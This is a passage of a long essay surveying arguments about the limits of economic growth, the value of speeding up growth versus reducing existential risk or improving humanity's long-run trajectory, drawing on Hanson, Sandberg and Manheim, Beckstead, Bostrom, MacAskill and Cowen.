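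*Recombinant growth* (Weitzman 1998) models people making new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells one of Weitzman's examples, in which Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred works and nobody tests the same pair twice, the stock of ideas grows by about 50% in the first round, 41% in the second, 52% in the third and 91% in the fourth. Before long there are far more pairs than anyone can test. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

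All this makes a strong case that people won't run out of new things to try. In *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, Romer takes it to explain why unlimited growth is possible with finite resources. But we can't infer how good the best recipes are from the number of possible ones. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof responded to one such calculation by asking how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream.

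Testing ideas takes people, energy and computers, so Weitzman's limit on processing applies. Krauss and Starkman estimated that no civilisation could ever process more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. If each test uses at least one bit, nobody could try every possible order of even 81 objects.

The quality of the best recipe found in 10¹²⁰ tests depends on how quickly recipes become rarer as they get better. If recipes one point better are ten times rarer, the best would be only about 120 points better than an ordinary one. If recipes ten times *as good* are ten times rarer, the best would be 10¹²⁰ times as good as an ordinary one, but value growing at 2% a year would rise by that factor in about 14,000 years. Reversible computers might allow more tests, and people can use theory to decide where to look, as they already do in chemistry. But squaring the number of tests would only double the 14,000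 years, and progress would still end at the best recipe that exists.

### How good could a life be?

Hanson thought it physically impossible for an atom to support 10¹⁴⁰ lives like ours, so the remaining question was whether one life could be 10¹⁴⁰ times better. Hanson imagined someone living at subsistence whose enjoyment rises with the square root of income. This person can either have today's average income, which is 20 times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, they get a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times higher; otherwise they stay at subsistence. Given how their enjoyment rises with income, they should choose the dice. Hanson didn't believe any human experience could be good enough to justify that choice.

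In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), Caplan replied by imagining a universe that contains only one person and a perfect virtual reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks happen. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked in reply whether the person would give up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of living in that universe. If they wouldn't, the experience is worth only a finite amount to them. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that unlimited wishes need not bring unlimited enjoyment, because people would satisfy their most important wishes first. If each wish adds half as much enjoyment as the one before, infinitely many wishes add only twice as much as the first.

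In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky supposes, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living a year made up entirely of such seconds, the total value would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times that of today's economy. Growth at 2% a year would reach that total in 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 years because he put ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of 2% growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

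Karnofsky doesn't claim to prove this is impossible. But people who could redesign experience so thoroughly would probably understand what makes it valuable, and could then move quickly to the best arrangements of matter. It would be odd if they instead improved by exactly 2% a year for thousands of years.

The gambles are less persuasive than they look because they depend on how enjoyment rises with income, and Hanson's square root is a generous assumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of enjoyment, the person at subsistence would refuse the dice gamble and accept only a chance of winning better than about 1 in 108. On this assumption, if population stayed constant, ten thousand years of Hanson's growth would add about 150 times as much enjoyment as the rise from subsistence to today's average income. That is hard to imagine in a human life, but far less absurd than 10¹⁴⁰.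 If enjoyment has a maximum, as Ramsey assumed, even an infinite income would not be worth a long-shot gamble.

Hanson and Karnofsky therefore have a good argument that wellbeing cannot grow exponentially for ten thousand years. Their argument does not establish the same limit for GDP, because GDP can rise a great deal while wellbeing rises only a little.

### What a factor of 10⁷⁰ would measure

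Statisticians measure growth by comparing one year's goods with those of a nearby year, using prices from around that time, and then multiplying the changes together. A 2% rise over one year has a fairly clear meaning, because people could buy roughly what they bought last year and 2% more. A 3 × 10⁷⁰-fold rise is the product of 8,200 such comparisons, and does not imply that anyone would swap 3 × 10⁷⁰ copies of the old economy for the new one.

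Growth in value is already hard to measure over 150 years. Jones puts American income per person at $1,800 in 1850 and $33,000 in the early 2000s, an 18-fold rise. Jones thinks this is probably too low, because standard price indices don't deal properly with new goods and longer lives. An American born in 1850 could expect to live only about 40 years, and nobody then could buy antibiotics or an electric light.

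GDP can also overstate progress. Murphy notes that some recorded growth rests on debt, a claim on future resources that may not exist. Karnofsky avoids this problem by considering only "really real" growth, meaning 2% more each year of whatever makes today's output valuable. Measured GDP could keep rising after that kind of growth stopped, as long as people slightly preferred each year's new goods to the previous year's, even if they were hardly any happier.

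### Can essentials become almost free?

Murphy's argument concerns prices and spending, so it applies to GDP directly. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year and output per unit of energy by about 1%, so output has grown by roughly 3% a year. Murphy expects both kinds of growth to stop. In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, on Do the Math, Murphy estimates that efficiency can improve only about twofold overall. Engines and power plants that turn heat into work account for about two thirds of American energy use, and they can't get much more than twice as efficient. At 1% a year, a twofold gain takes 70 years.

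Once physical growth ends, all further growth must come from activities that need hardly any energy or materials, such as counselling or trading art. If these make up half the economy at that point and total output keeps growing tenfold each century, physical goods would fall to 5% of output after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. People would eventually spend only a trivial part of their income on all their food and energy.

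Murphy finds this absurd. Everyone has to eat and the supply can't grow, so if food were that cheap, one rich person could buy it all and raise the price. Farmers would also earn so little that they couldn't afford what everyone else enjoyed. Murphy concludes that essentials must keep some minimum share of the economy and growth stops once they reach it. If that minimum is 25%, output grows only twofold after physical growth ends. If it is one part in a million, output grows 500,000-fold, which takes about 570 years.

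Necessity alone doesn't make things expensive. People need water to live, yet it is cheap wherever it is plentiful. Murphy is right that an essential in short supply would not stay cheap, but wrong to conclude that this would stop growth. If the supply of food stays fixed while incomes rise, its price can rise in line with incomes. Food then keeps the same share of spending, farmers' pay keeps up with everyone else's, and the rest of the economy can keep growing.

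GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate of the economy's parts, weighted by each part's share of spending. If people spend a quarter of their income on essentials whose quantity never changes, and everything else grows by 3% a year, GDP grows by 2.25% a year. A minimum share of spending on essentials therefore slows growth but doesn't stop it.

Growth would stop only if essentials' share of GDP climbed towards 100%. This happens when people cannot easily replace a scarce input with something else, a condition called low elasticity of substitution, which economists debated in the 1970s. Landowners' falling share of income suggests that it hasn't happened yet. But supplies of food and energy were growing while that share fell, so the record doesn't show what would happen if they stopped growing. Murphy's argument gives good reason to think that essentials won't become almost free. Whether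 GDP must level off still depends on how far everything else can improve on a fixed supply of energy.

### How far GDP has separated from energy use

In Murphy's best fit to the data, the energy used per unit of world output has fallen by 1.1% a year. At that rate, the output from each joule doubles every 63 years. Energy use has kept rising because output has grown faster than this.

The fall is about 1% a year, similar to the rate at which appliances, lighting and transport have become more efficient, which suggests that much of it may come from gains that will run out. National figures can also be misleading. Murphy cites a study that found much of Switzerland's apparent separation came from moving industry abroad.

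In *Past production constrains current energy demands*, Garrett, Grasselli and Keen argue that economic output is still fundamentally tied to energy use. They compare the world's energy use each year with all the output it had produced up to then, adjusted for inflation. Between 1980 and 2017, the ratio stayed close to 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars, varying by about 2%. They infer that people need energy to sustain everything past production has built, so new production adds to energy demand even when each dollar of output uses less energy than before.

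This is weaker evidence than the steady ratio suggests. Two quantities that grow smoothly at similar rates keep a nearly constant ratio for decades whether or not one causes the other. The ratio depends on a guess about how much people had produced by the year 1, and doubling that guess lowers the ratio to 5.2. The ratio also can't stay constant if energy use levels off. Garrett and colleagues accept that output could then remain positive, with all of it going to consumption and upkeep, so the running total of output would keep rising while energy use stayed flat.

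Output can grow somewhat faster than energy use for decades, but there is no period on record in which world output grew for long while world energy use stayed flat. If energy use did stay flat, a thousand years of 2% growth would need each joule to yield 400 million times as much value as today. People have never tested anything close to that, so past trends aren't enough to determine whether it is possible.

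### Finite physics and finite value

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg and co-authors suggested studying the "physics of value". They wondered whether there is a limit to the value a kilogram of matter can embody, as there is to the information it can store.

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that value must have an upper limit. They start with growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the galaxy, which would multiply output by 10⁸⁶⁰. They then imagine turning the whole galaxy into plutonium worth about $5 a milligram, which would be an average return of only 0.075% a year on humanity's present wealth over the same period. If all the galaxy's mass, including dark matter, became 4 × 10⁴⁰ people who each produced a googol (10¹⁰⁰) dollars a year, the average return would still be only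 0.3%.

Sandberg and Manheim also give a general argument that does not depend on money. Under the Bekenstein bound, the galaxy can store at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits, so it has a finite number of possible states. They treat value as something that guides choices between states. If someone ranks a finite number of states, the best is only a finite number of steps above the worst.

One of those steps could still be infinitely large. For instance, someone might say that no number of blueberries is worth one banana. But the galaxy has enough mass for fewer than 10⁴⁶ blueberries, so valuing a banana at 10⁴⁶ blueberries would lead to the same choices. Finite numbers can represent any such preference in this way.

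Gambles are harder to deal with, because someone might accept any chance of a prize, however small. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince the person that they had won. Because the universe can hold only a limited amount of evidence, they put the lowest meaningful probability at about one in exp(10¹²³). The number exp(10¹²³), which is *e* raised to the power 10¹²³, is their figure for the possible quantum states of the visible universe.

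This is a good argument that value is finite, if you accept that value is whatever guides choices. But the limit is so high that it barely restricts growth. The table shows how long growth at 2% a year could last under this limit and several lower ones. Unenumerated (2009), a blog that replied to Hanson, questioned whether atoms are the right thing to count. Counting bits instead raises the limit by a factor of about 10³⁶. A reader of Karnofsky suggested that larger minds might get more value from each unit of matter. The fifth row allows for this by making value rise with the square of the number of atoms.

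| What limits output | Multiple of today's output | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| One present world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10⁷⁰ | 8,100 |
| A perfect year for every atom | 3 × 10⁷⁷ | 9,000 |
| One present world economy per bit the galaxy can store | 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ | 12,400 |
| A googol dollars a year for every 70 kg of the galaxy | 4 × 10¹²⁶ | 14,700 |
| Value that rises with the square of the number of atoms | 10¹⁴⁰ | 16,300 |
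| The largest ratio of values a decision could involve | exp(10¹²³) | 5 × 10¹²⁴ |

The first five rows differ by 70 orders of magnitude, but all give between 8,000 and 17,000 years. The last row gives a time far longer than any star will burn, because that limit depends on the number of possible arrangements of matter, not the amount of matter. So a finite limit on value implies that growth must end within ten or twenty thousand years only if value also rises roughly in line with the atoms, energy or bits that people use. Sandberg and Manheim call it inescapable that long-run growth can be no faster than the cube of time, but this too assumes a maximum value per kilogram.

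The premise is plausible, because an arrangement is worth something only once somebody makes it, and making it takes matter, energy and time. A reader gains nothing from novels that nobody has written or that she has no time to read. For the number of possible arrangements to matter, the best ones would have to be almost unimaginably better than the ones we know. Nobody has disproved this or given a reason to expect it.

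### If the physics is wrong

Sandberg and Manheim admit that unknown physics might allow infinite matter, energy or computation, but they doubt it for two reasons. New theories usually refine old ones, as Einstein's account of gravity refined Newton's, and they have tended to add limits. Relativity, for example, rules out speeds that Newton's mechanics allowed.

Even a small chance of infinite value causes difficulties for people who multiply values by probabilities, because its expected value is infinitely greater than that of any finite future. One reader of *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, put the chance that physics is wrong about finiteness at more than 0.1%. The reader thought this too high to dismiss as we would dismiss a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for our wallet.

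Sandberg and Manheim reply that people need not choose the option with the higher average payoff in a gamble that happens only once. Someone who can repeat a bet many times does well to take a 60% chance of $200 over a certain $100, because wins and losses even out to about $120 per bet. A bet on which physical laws are true can't be repeated, so this reason for following the average doesn't apply to it.

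Infinite values also give little guidance, because a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance of infinite value both have an infinite expected value. Anyone choosing between them has to compare the probabilities directly. Extinction would reduce the chance to zero, so survival matters even to someone who bets on limitless growth.

Very long but finite growth is easier to reason about. Suppose output grows by 2% a year for a billion years and wellbeing grows in proportion. A one-year speed-up would make every later year 2% better, which is as valuable as raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51%. If output stayed level for the billion years, the same speed-up would add only a billionth to the total value. Total wellbeing would be greater in the growing future than in the level one by a factor with more than eight million digits. Someone who weights each outcome strictly by its probability would therefore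 find that even a tiny chance of the growing future outweighs everything else, and should care a great deal about speed.

That result needs wellbeing itself to grow exponentially, which Hanson's dice and Karnofsky's perfect year make hard to believe. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, exponential growth in GDP raises wellbeing only linearly. A one-year speed-up then adds two parts in a billion to total wellbeing over a billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about five million years, half the delay that Bostrom's formula gives for a plateau of the same length.

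## 2013 to 2025: speed-ups and trajectory changes

Bostrom compared a civilisation that reaches its ceiling late with one that never reaches it. But two civilisations that reach the same ceiling at the same time could still live very differently, because their governments or values differ. In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) allowed for such differences by sorting the good that people can do into three kinds.

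Beckstead pictures the world's "development trajectory" as a set of graphs over time, which might show how rich or how happy people are. The proximate benefit of curing a child's blindness is that the child has a better life. The cure also speeds up development, because the child will probably grow up to be more productive, which moves the world along its graphs slightly faster. A trajectory change changes the graphs themselves. Even a small event can do this slightly, and Beckstead gives the example of losing a species of dolphin that people love.

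To tell a speed-up from a trajectory change, it helps to ask what would have happened otherwise. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison mostly made it arrive sooner. If a different group of men had drafted the US Constitution, nobody would have written the same document a few years later. Beckstead compares trajectory changes like this to the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep because so many have learned it, but is interested in effects that last far longer.

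Beckstead's dissertation then compares the three kinds of benefit by counting years. Beckstead estimates that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. The expected future is therefore at least 10 billion years, so cutting extinction risk by one in a million adds at least 10,000 expected years. By contrast, Beckstead thinks people could realistically speed up this century's progress by a few decades at best.

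Nearly all of this depends on the 100-trillion-year figure. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years gives only 10 million expected years, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth ten years, no more than a modest speed-up. A one-in-a-thousand cut would still be worth 10,000 years.

The comparison also assumes that the value of one period of history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. Beckstead tests this assumption by imagining that world leaders decide to fund an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a large population with wonderful lives once existed in an unreachable part of the universe. It would be odd for the leaders to decide that the defence mattered less because of this discovery. But anyone who thinks that additional happy lives have less and less value may have to accept that it did.

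### Growth at 2% and at 3%

If the ceiling on output is a million times today's level, growth at 2% a year reaches it in about 698 years, and growth at 3% in about 467. The faster world gets there 230 years earlier, and after year 698 the two worlds are the same. If civilisation then lasts a million years, and the extra speed doesn't make it end sooner, those 230 years are about 0.02% of the total.

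Even that overstates the gain, because life in the slower world also improves during those years. If each doubling of output adds the same amount of wellbeing, the faster world gains at most the equivalent of 115 years at the ceiling.

By Bostrom's formula, raising the chance of reaching the ceiling by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years there, over 40 times as much as the 230-year head start from keeping growth at 3% instead of 2% for nearly five centuries. Making every year at the ceiling 0.1% better, a change too small for most people to notice, is worth 1,000 years, over four times as much as the head start.

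As in Bostrom's comparison, the result would change if the plateau lasted only a thousand years, because 230 years is a large share of that time. People who live before the economy reaches the ceiling would also gain a lot from faster growth. After 100 years the faster world is 2.7 times as rich as the slower one, and when it reaches the ceiling it is almost 100 times as rich.

### Why past progress is a poor guide

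People often defend faster growth by pointing to how much good growth has already done. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts this argument for people living in the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, and thinks society underrates these gains. But he thinks the argument fails over longer periods.

Progress and better lives have gone together because better technology improves life when it arrives and helps people develop still better technology soon afterwards. The historical record is therefore a guide to the future only while that process continues. Christiano cites Hanson's calculation about atoms as a reason to think the process must eventually stop. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same things would have happened afterwards,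 a hundred years sooner.

Christiano concludes that progress today won't raise the quality of life of our distant descendants. This is true at any date after a world with faster progress and a world without it have both levelled off, but the faster world still spends more years at the maximum level. Those extra years are unimportant only compared with what else people could do for the long run.

Christiano thinks it is better to change the relative speeds of different kinds of progress than to speed up progress overall. Most threats to the long-run future come from technology that does not yet exist, so faster overall progress brings the threats forward almost as quickly as the means of dealing with them. It matters more whether people learn to solve problems faster than they learn to create them. Christiano considers this differential progress about ten times as important as progress in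 general. For example, he thinks understanding how AI will develop is probably more important than making it arrive sooner.

### From survival to any lasting improvement

Bostrom later turned the case against extinction into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, argued that Bostrom's reasoning supports the wider aim of making the whole future better. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is valuable because it gains one per cent of the value of a very long future, so anything else that improved the whole future by the same amount would be just as good.

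Slightly better moral values might do this if later generations inherited them. We can usually expect future people to solve the problems we leave them, but not if their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or if a bad convention has become too hard to replace.

Preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better, but Beckstead points out that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, because it may be harder or many people may already be working on it. Small trajectory changes are also difficult to plan. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for example. The best approach may therefore be an indirect one, such as improving education, science or political institutions.

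Bostrom replied that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, until it amounts to "do what is best" and gives no guidance. He also argued that permanently entering a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe, while civilisations that are good enough might all approach the best possible course over time. If nearly every future is either very good or very bad, improving the odds of a very good one is all that matters. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question but didn't think anyone could be highly confident of the answer.

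MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, doubt that futures fall into two groups at opposite extremes of value. Different societies might divide the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. They also describe a case in which following Maxipok would be a mistake. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Following Maxipok means choosing the government, which leaves 95% of the future's potential value in expectation, whereas accepting the risk leaves 99%.

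### When speed changes direction

A pure speed-up would shift all of Beckstead's graphs left by the same amount, which hardly any real policy does. A country that grows faster than its neighbours gains influence over them, and extra money for a laboratory can change which technology is developed first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that fast technological development could produce extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society has worked out how to use them well.

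Beckstead's dissertation gives a rough example in which speed helps. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. Suppose also that getting through this period in 99 years instead of 100 makes war between those powers 1% less likely. A one-year speed-up then cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If the expected future is 10 billion years long, that reduction is worth 100 years, a hundred times the value of the year itself.

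Beckstead accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years, but thinks the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If he is right, the long-run value of faster growth lies mostly in its side effects, and nobody can tell from the growth rate alone whether those are good or bad.

Relative growth rates matter too. If two rival powers start out equal, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2%, the first will be twice as large after 70 years. If they then permanently divide the resources of space in proportion to their size, the faster power gets two thirds instead of half. If it uses resources 1% better than its rival, the whole future becomes about 0.17% better, which is worth 1,700 years on a million-year plateau. If it uses them 1% worse, the loss is about as large. Either effect is about seven times as large as that of reaching the ceiling 230 years early.

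Timing can also determine whether an arrangement becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for ten years and uses them to gain another 20. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at almost any intellectual task, arrives during those 20 years, the dictator might use it to hold power indefinitely. They therefore suggest slowing some decisions, for example through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or treaties that expire unless governments renew them.

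### Do small changes last?

Trajectory changes outweigh speed-ups only if they persist, and most changes in history have faded. On the million-year plateau, a permanent 1% improvement is worth as much as 10,000 extra years on the plateau. If the improvement halves every thousand years, it is worth only about 14. To match the 230-year head start, it would need a half-life of about 16,000 years, roughly three times the length of recorded history.

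William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) disputes the view that extinction is the only event whose effects we can expect to last. He argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less. In the 2%-against-3% example, one percentage point would then be worth 2,500 years, still more than ten times the head start.

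MacAskill also argues that constant change in the past doesn't mean that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have failed to lock in the future because they die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they die. AGI could remove all these obstacles. A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and consult the original version to check that later ones had not drifted. Digital rulers wouldn't age, and people could design new minds to share their values. Once people had discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions would no longer disrupt the regime.

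MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the long-run future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi think a permanent "lock-in" of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. These are personal estimates with little evidence behind them. The strongest part of the case is that engineers can restore a digital system exactly from a copy, whereas no court or church can bring back its founders. But this shows only that somebody could preserve a constitution for a very long time if nobody stopped them.

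But the improvement doesn't need to be certain to last. On the million-year plateau, a 1% improvement with a one-in-40 chance of lasting the whole time is worth 250 years, slightly more than the head start. People must also predict which change would be an improvement, and that is often harder than making it last.

### How well people use the ceiling

A ceiling limits how much energy and matter people have, but they could still use it well or badly. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) treats how well they use it as a separate problem from survival. He defines "surviving" as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

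MacAskill illustrates the comparison by assuming an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, is only 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best future's value. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last two apply the same method to more optimistic views of the future.

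| Chance of survival | Value of the future if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best possible use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

Speeding growth up looks even less valuable by this measure. If people at the ceiling achieve only 10% of the value they could, a 230-year head start is worth 23 years of the best feasible future. Over a million-year plateau, raising that share from 10% to 11% is worth 10,000 such years, over 400 times as much.

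The low estimate of Flourishing depends heavily on what makes a future valuable. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people living in peace, with clean nature and a choice of cultures. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, this society is worth a tiny fraction of the best possible future, because about 10²² star systems are within reach. But their common-sense intuition is that no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. That would make the utopia worth at least a thousandth of the best future. Intuitively, it seems to be worth a significant fraction of the best. If so, the last two rows of the table may be closer to the truth.

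MacAskill and Assadi object that a limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be, since ten times as many people in agony seems much worse. If there is no such limit, a civilisation where some groups flourish and others create suffering could still fall far short of the best possible future.

The disagreement with Bostrom is also partly about definitions. A future that permanently achieves only 10% of what was possible has lost most of humanity's potential, so many people would call it an existential catastrophe. MacAskill uses the term only for a near-total loss. On the broader definition, work on existential risk includes much of the work on Flourishing, though not improving a future from 80% to 85% of the best.

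MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to working on Flourishing is that knowing a problem is larger doesn't mean knowing how to solve it. He therefore claims only that such work is roughly as important as preventing catastrophe. His suggestions include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding carefully who may claim resources in space.

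## 2014 to 2024: two reasons why speed might still matter

A 230-year head start is tiny compared with a million-year plateau. But if civilisation lasts only a few centuries, most of its years come before the economy reaches a ceiling, and faster growth improves nearly all of them. Faster growth may also change the chance of reaching the ceiling, because it changes how long people are exposed to dangers such as nuclear weapons.

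### Growth as a moral goal

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that societies should aim for the highest rate of growth they can sustain, as long as they respect human rights. He borrows the Chicago economist Frank Knight's image of a "Crusonia plant" that grows forever. Cowen thinks a modern, well-run economy is the closest real equivalent, because people seldom lose good ideas and each generation builds on those of the last.

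Like Ramsey, Cowen gives future wellbeing as much weight as present wellbeing. He defends this in the 2018 Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, where he imagines astronauts who leave at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged very little. It would be absurd, he says, to care less about their safety because their ship was faster.

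Without discounting, small differences in growth add up to very large ones. Advisor Perspectives' *Economic Growth and the Debt We Owe to Our Distant Future* (2018), a review of the book, repeats Cowen's example that one extra percentage point of growth a year for 120 years would have made Mexico more than three times as rich.

Cowen also thinks growth avoids an old problem in economics. Most policies help some people and harm others, and many economists doubt that anyone can say whether the overall result is better. But if one society has three to five times the living standard of another, Cowen thinks it is obviously better, whatever happened to particular people along the way. He treats growth as a rule to follow because each exception leaves later generations much worse off.

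### If the end comes soon

Cowen doesn't expect civilisation to last very long. He told Wiblin that the most likely future was an average of 10 billion people living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He put the chance of a collapse into violent poverty within 1,000 years at 10% or more. When Wiblin asked whether the economy would level off once people had found the best use for all the matter they could reach, Cowen answered that the world would end first.

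The more precise and often-quoted figure of 700 or 800 years comes from a talk Tyler Cowen gave at Stanford. He described it as half joking and half serious in a 2020 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, and called it generous in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*. His reason is that a catastrophic war, though unlikely in any one year, becomes almost certain over enough years, especially if weapons of mass destruction become cheap.

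The table shows how much the length of the future matters. It compares a world growing at 3% a year with one growing at 2%. Both have a constant population and a ceiling on output of a million times today's level. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, starting from Hanson's subsistence level of a twentieth of today's average income. Both worlds end on the same date, an assumption that Ord later examined.

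| Years until the end | Share of those years that faster growth improves | Gain in total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 12% |
| 300 | 100% | 25% |
| 500 | 100% | 30% |
| 750 | 93% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% |

If the end comes in 750 years, the extra growth is worth as much as removing a 20% risk of immediate extinction. Very few policies could do that much good, so in that case Cowen is right that growth outweighs most other goals. If the end comes in 10,000 years, the same growth is worth only as much as reducing that risk by one percentage point. The growth would still bring large benefits to billions of people, but a modest improvement in safety would do as much good. Cowen, however, told Wiblin that even 10,000 years would be long enough for the benefits of higher growth to dominate the moral calculation.

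Cowen's own view of how good life can get weakens the case further. He told Wiblin that people could perhaps make human life twice as good and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times better. On the scale in the table, making life twice as good requires 20 times the income. Growth at 3% would reach that income 50 years sooner than growth at 2%, and the gain over 750 years would be less than 2%. Cowen could answer that he values things besides wellbeing, such as great art, and that he expects people who had made life as good as possible to turn to supporting more lives.

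### Can people change the date?

The table treats the end of civilisation as a fixed date, but Cowen expects it to come from war, which people can make more or less likely. If the yearly risk is constant and civilisation lasts 750 years on average, that risk is about 0.133%. On the same scale of wellbeing, growing at 3% instead of 2% until the economy reaches its ceiling raises the expected total by about 11%. Permanently cutting the yearly risk by about 8%, from 0.133% to 0.123%, has the same effect, and halving it more than doubles the total.

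Permanent cuts in risk may be hard to achieve, and Thorstad showed that a temporary cut is worth much less when the danger keeps coming back. So a fairer comparison might cover just one century. Growing at 3% for a century and then returning to 2% raises the expected total by about 4%. Reducing the chance that civilisation ends in that century from 12.5% to 8.7% does the same, so the choice depends on which is easier to achieve.

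Cowen thinks raising growth is easier than reducing the risk of nuclear war. He calls nuclear weapons the number one issue and recommends that people work on reducing the risk, but he doesn't know what most people could do about it, whereas plenty of people can do something to raise growth. He also thinks growth and stability usually go together, since poor countries are easier to conquer and a stagnant country has less to spend on defence or on stopping an asteroid. His disagreement with people who prioritise survival is smaller than it looks. Early drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* had much more about existential risk, and he cut it because other authors had covered it.

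As with Thorstad's pessimistic estimates, the case for faster growth holds only if the short horizon is nearly certain. Even a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a million years instead of 750 cuts the gain from faster growth from 20% of the expected total to under 1%. Cowen replies that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. He admits that the same objection can apply to his own argument, since sustained growth may itself be an unlikely reward.

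Cowen told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his argument works only if the time horizon is neither too long nor too short. If it were very long, people would care only about safety. He conceded to Wiblin that maximising growth would also no longer be the right aim if the end were very close. Because his argument holds only between these limits, it cannot show that speed matters more than survival in general.

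### Risks that build up and risks that come with a step

When Wiblin pressed Cowen on danger, Cowen said that we can't slam on the brakes because the car would careen off the cliff. He meant that people already live with nuclear weapons and can't go back to a world without them, so the best hope is better technology for managing them.

Bostrom gave economists the terms for this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up over the time spent in it. For example, the longer people live without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely they are to be hit by a large one. A step risk, which later writers also call a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, such as by building a new kind of weapon or machine. Its size need not depend on how long the move takes.

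A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 18% over 200 years, or 9.5% if people get through the dangerous period in 100 years. But if people must make three inventions that each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 14% whether they make them in 30 years or in 300.

Bostrom saw little reason to hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. He therefore thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable.

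Natural dangers are too small to justify hurrying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. A species facing that risk would have about a 10% chance of surviving two million years, roughly the age of our genus, *Homo*. If the risk were much higher, our ancestors' survival would have been very unlikely. At this rate, waiting a century adds at most about a hundredth of a percentage point of risk.

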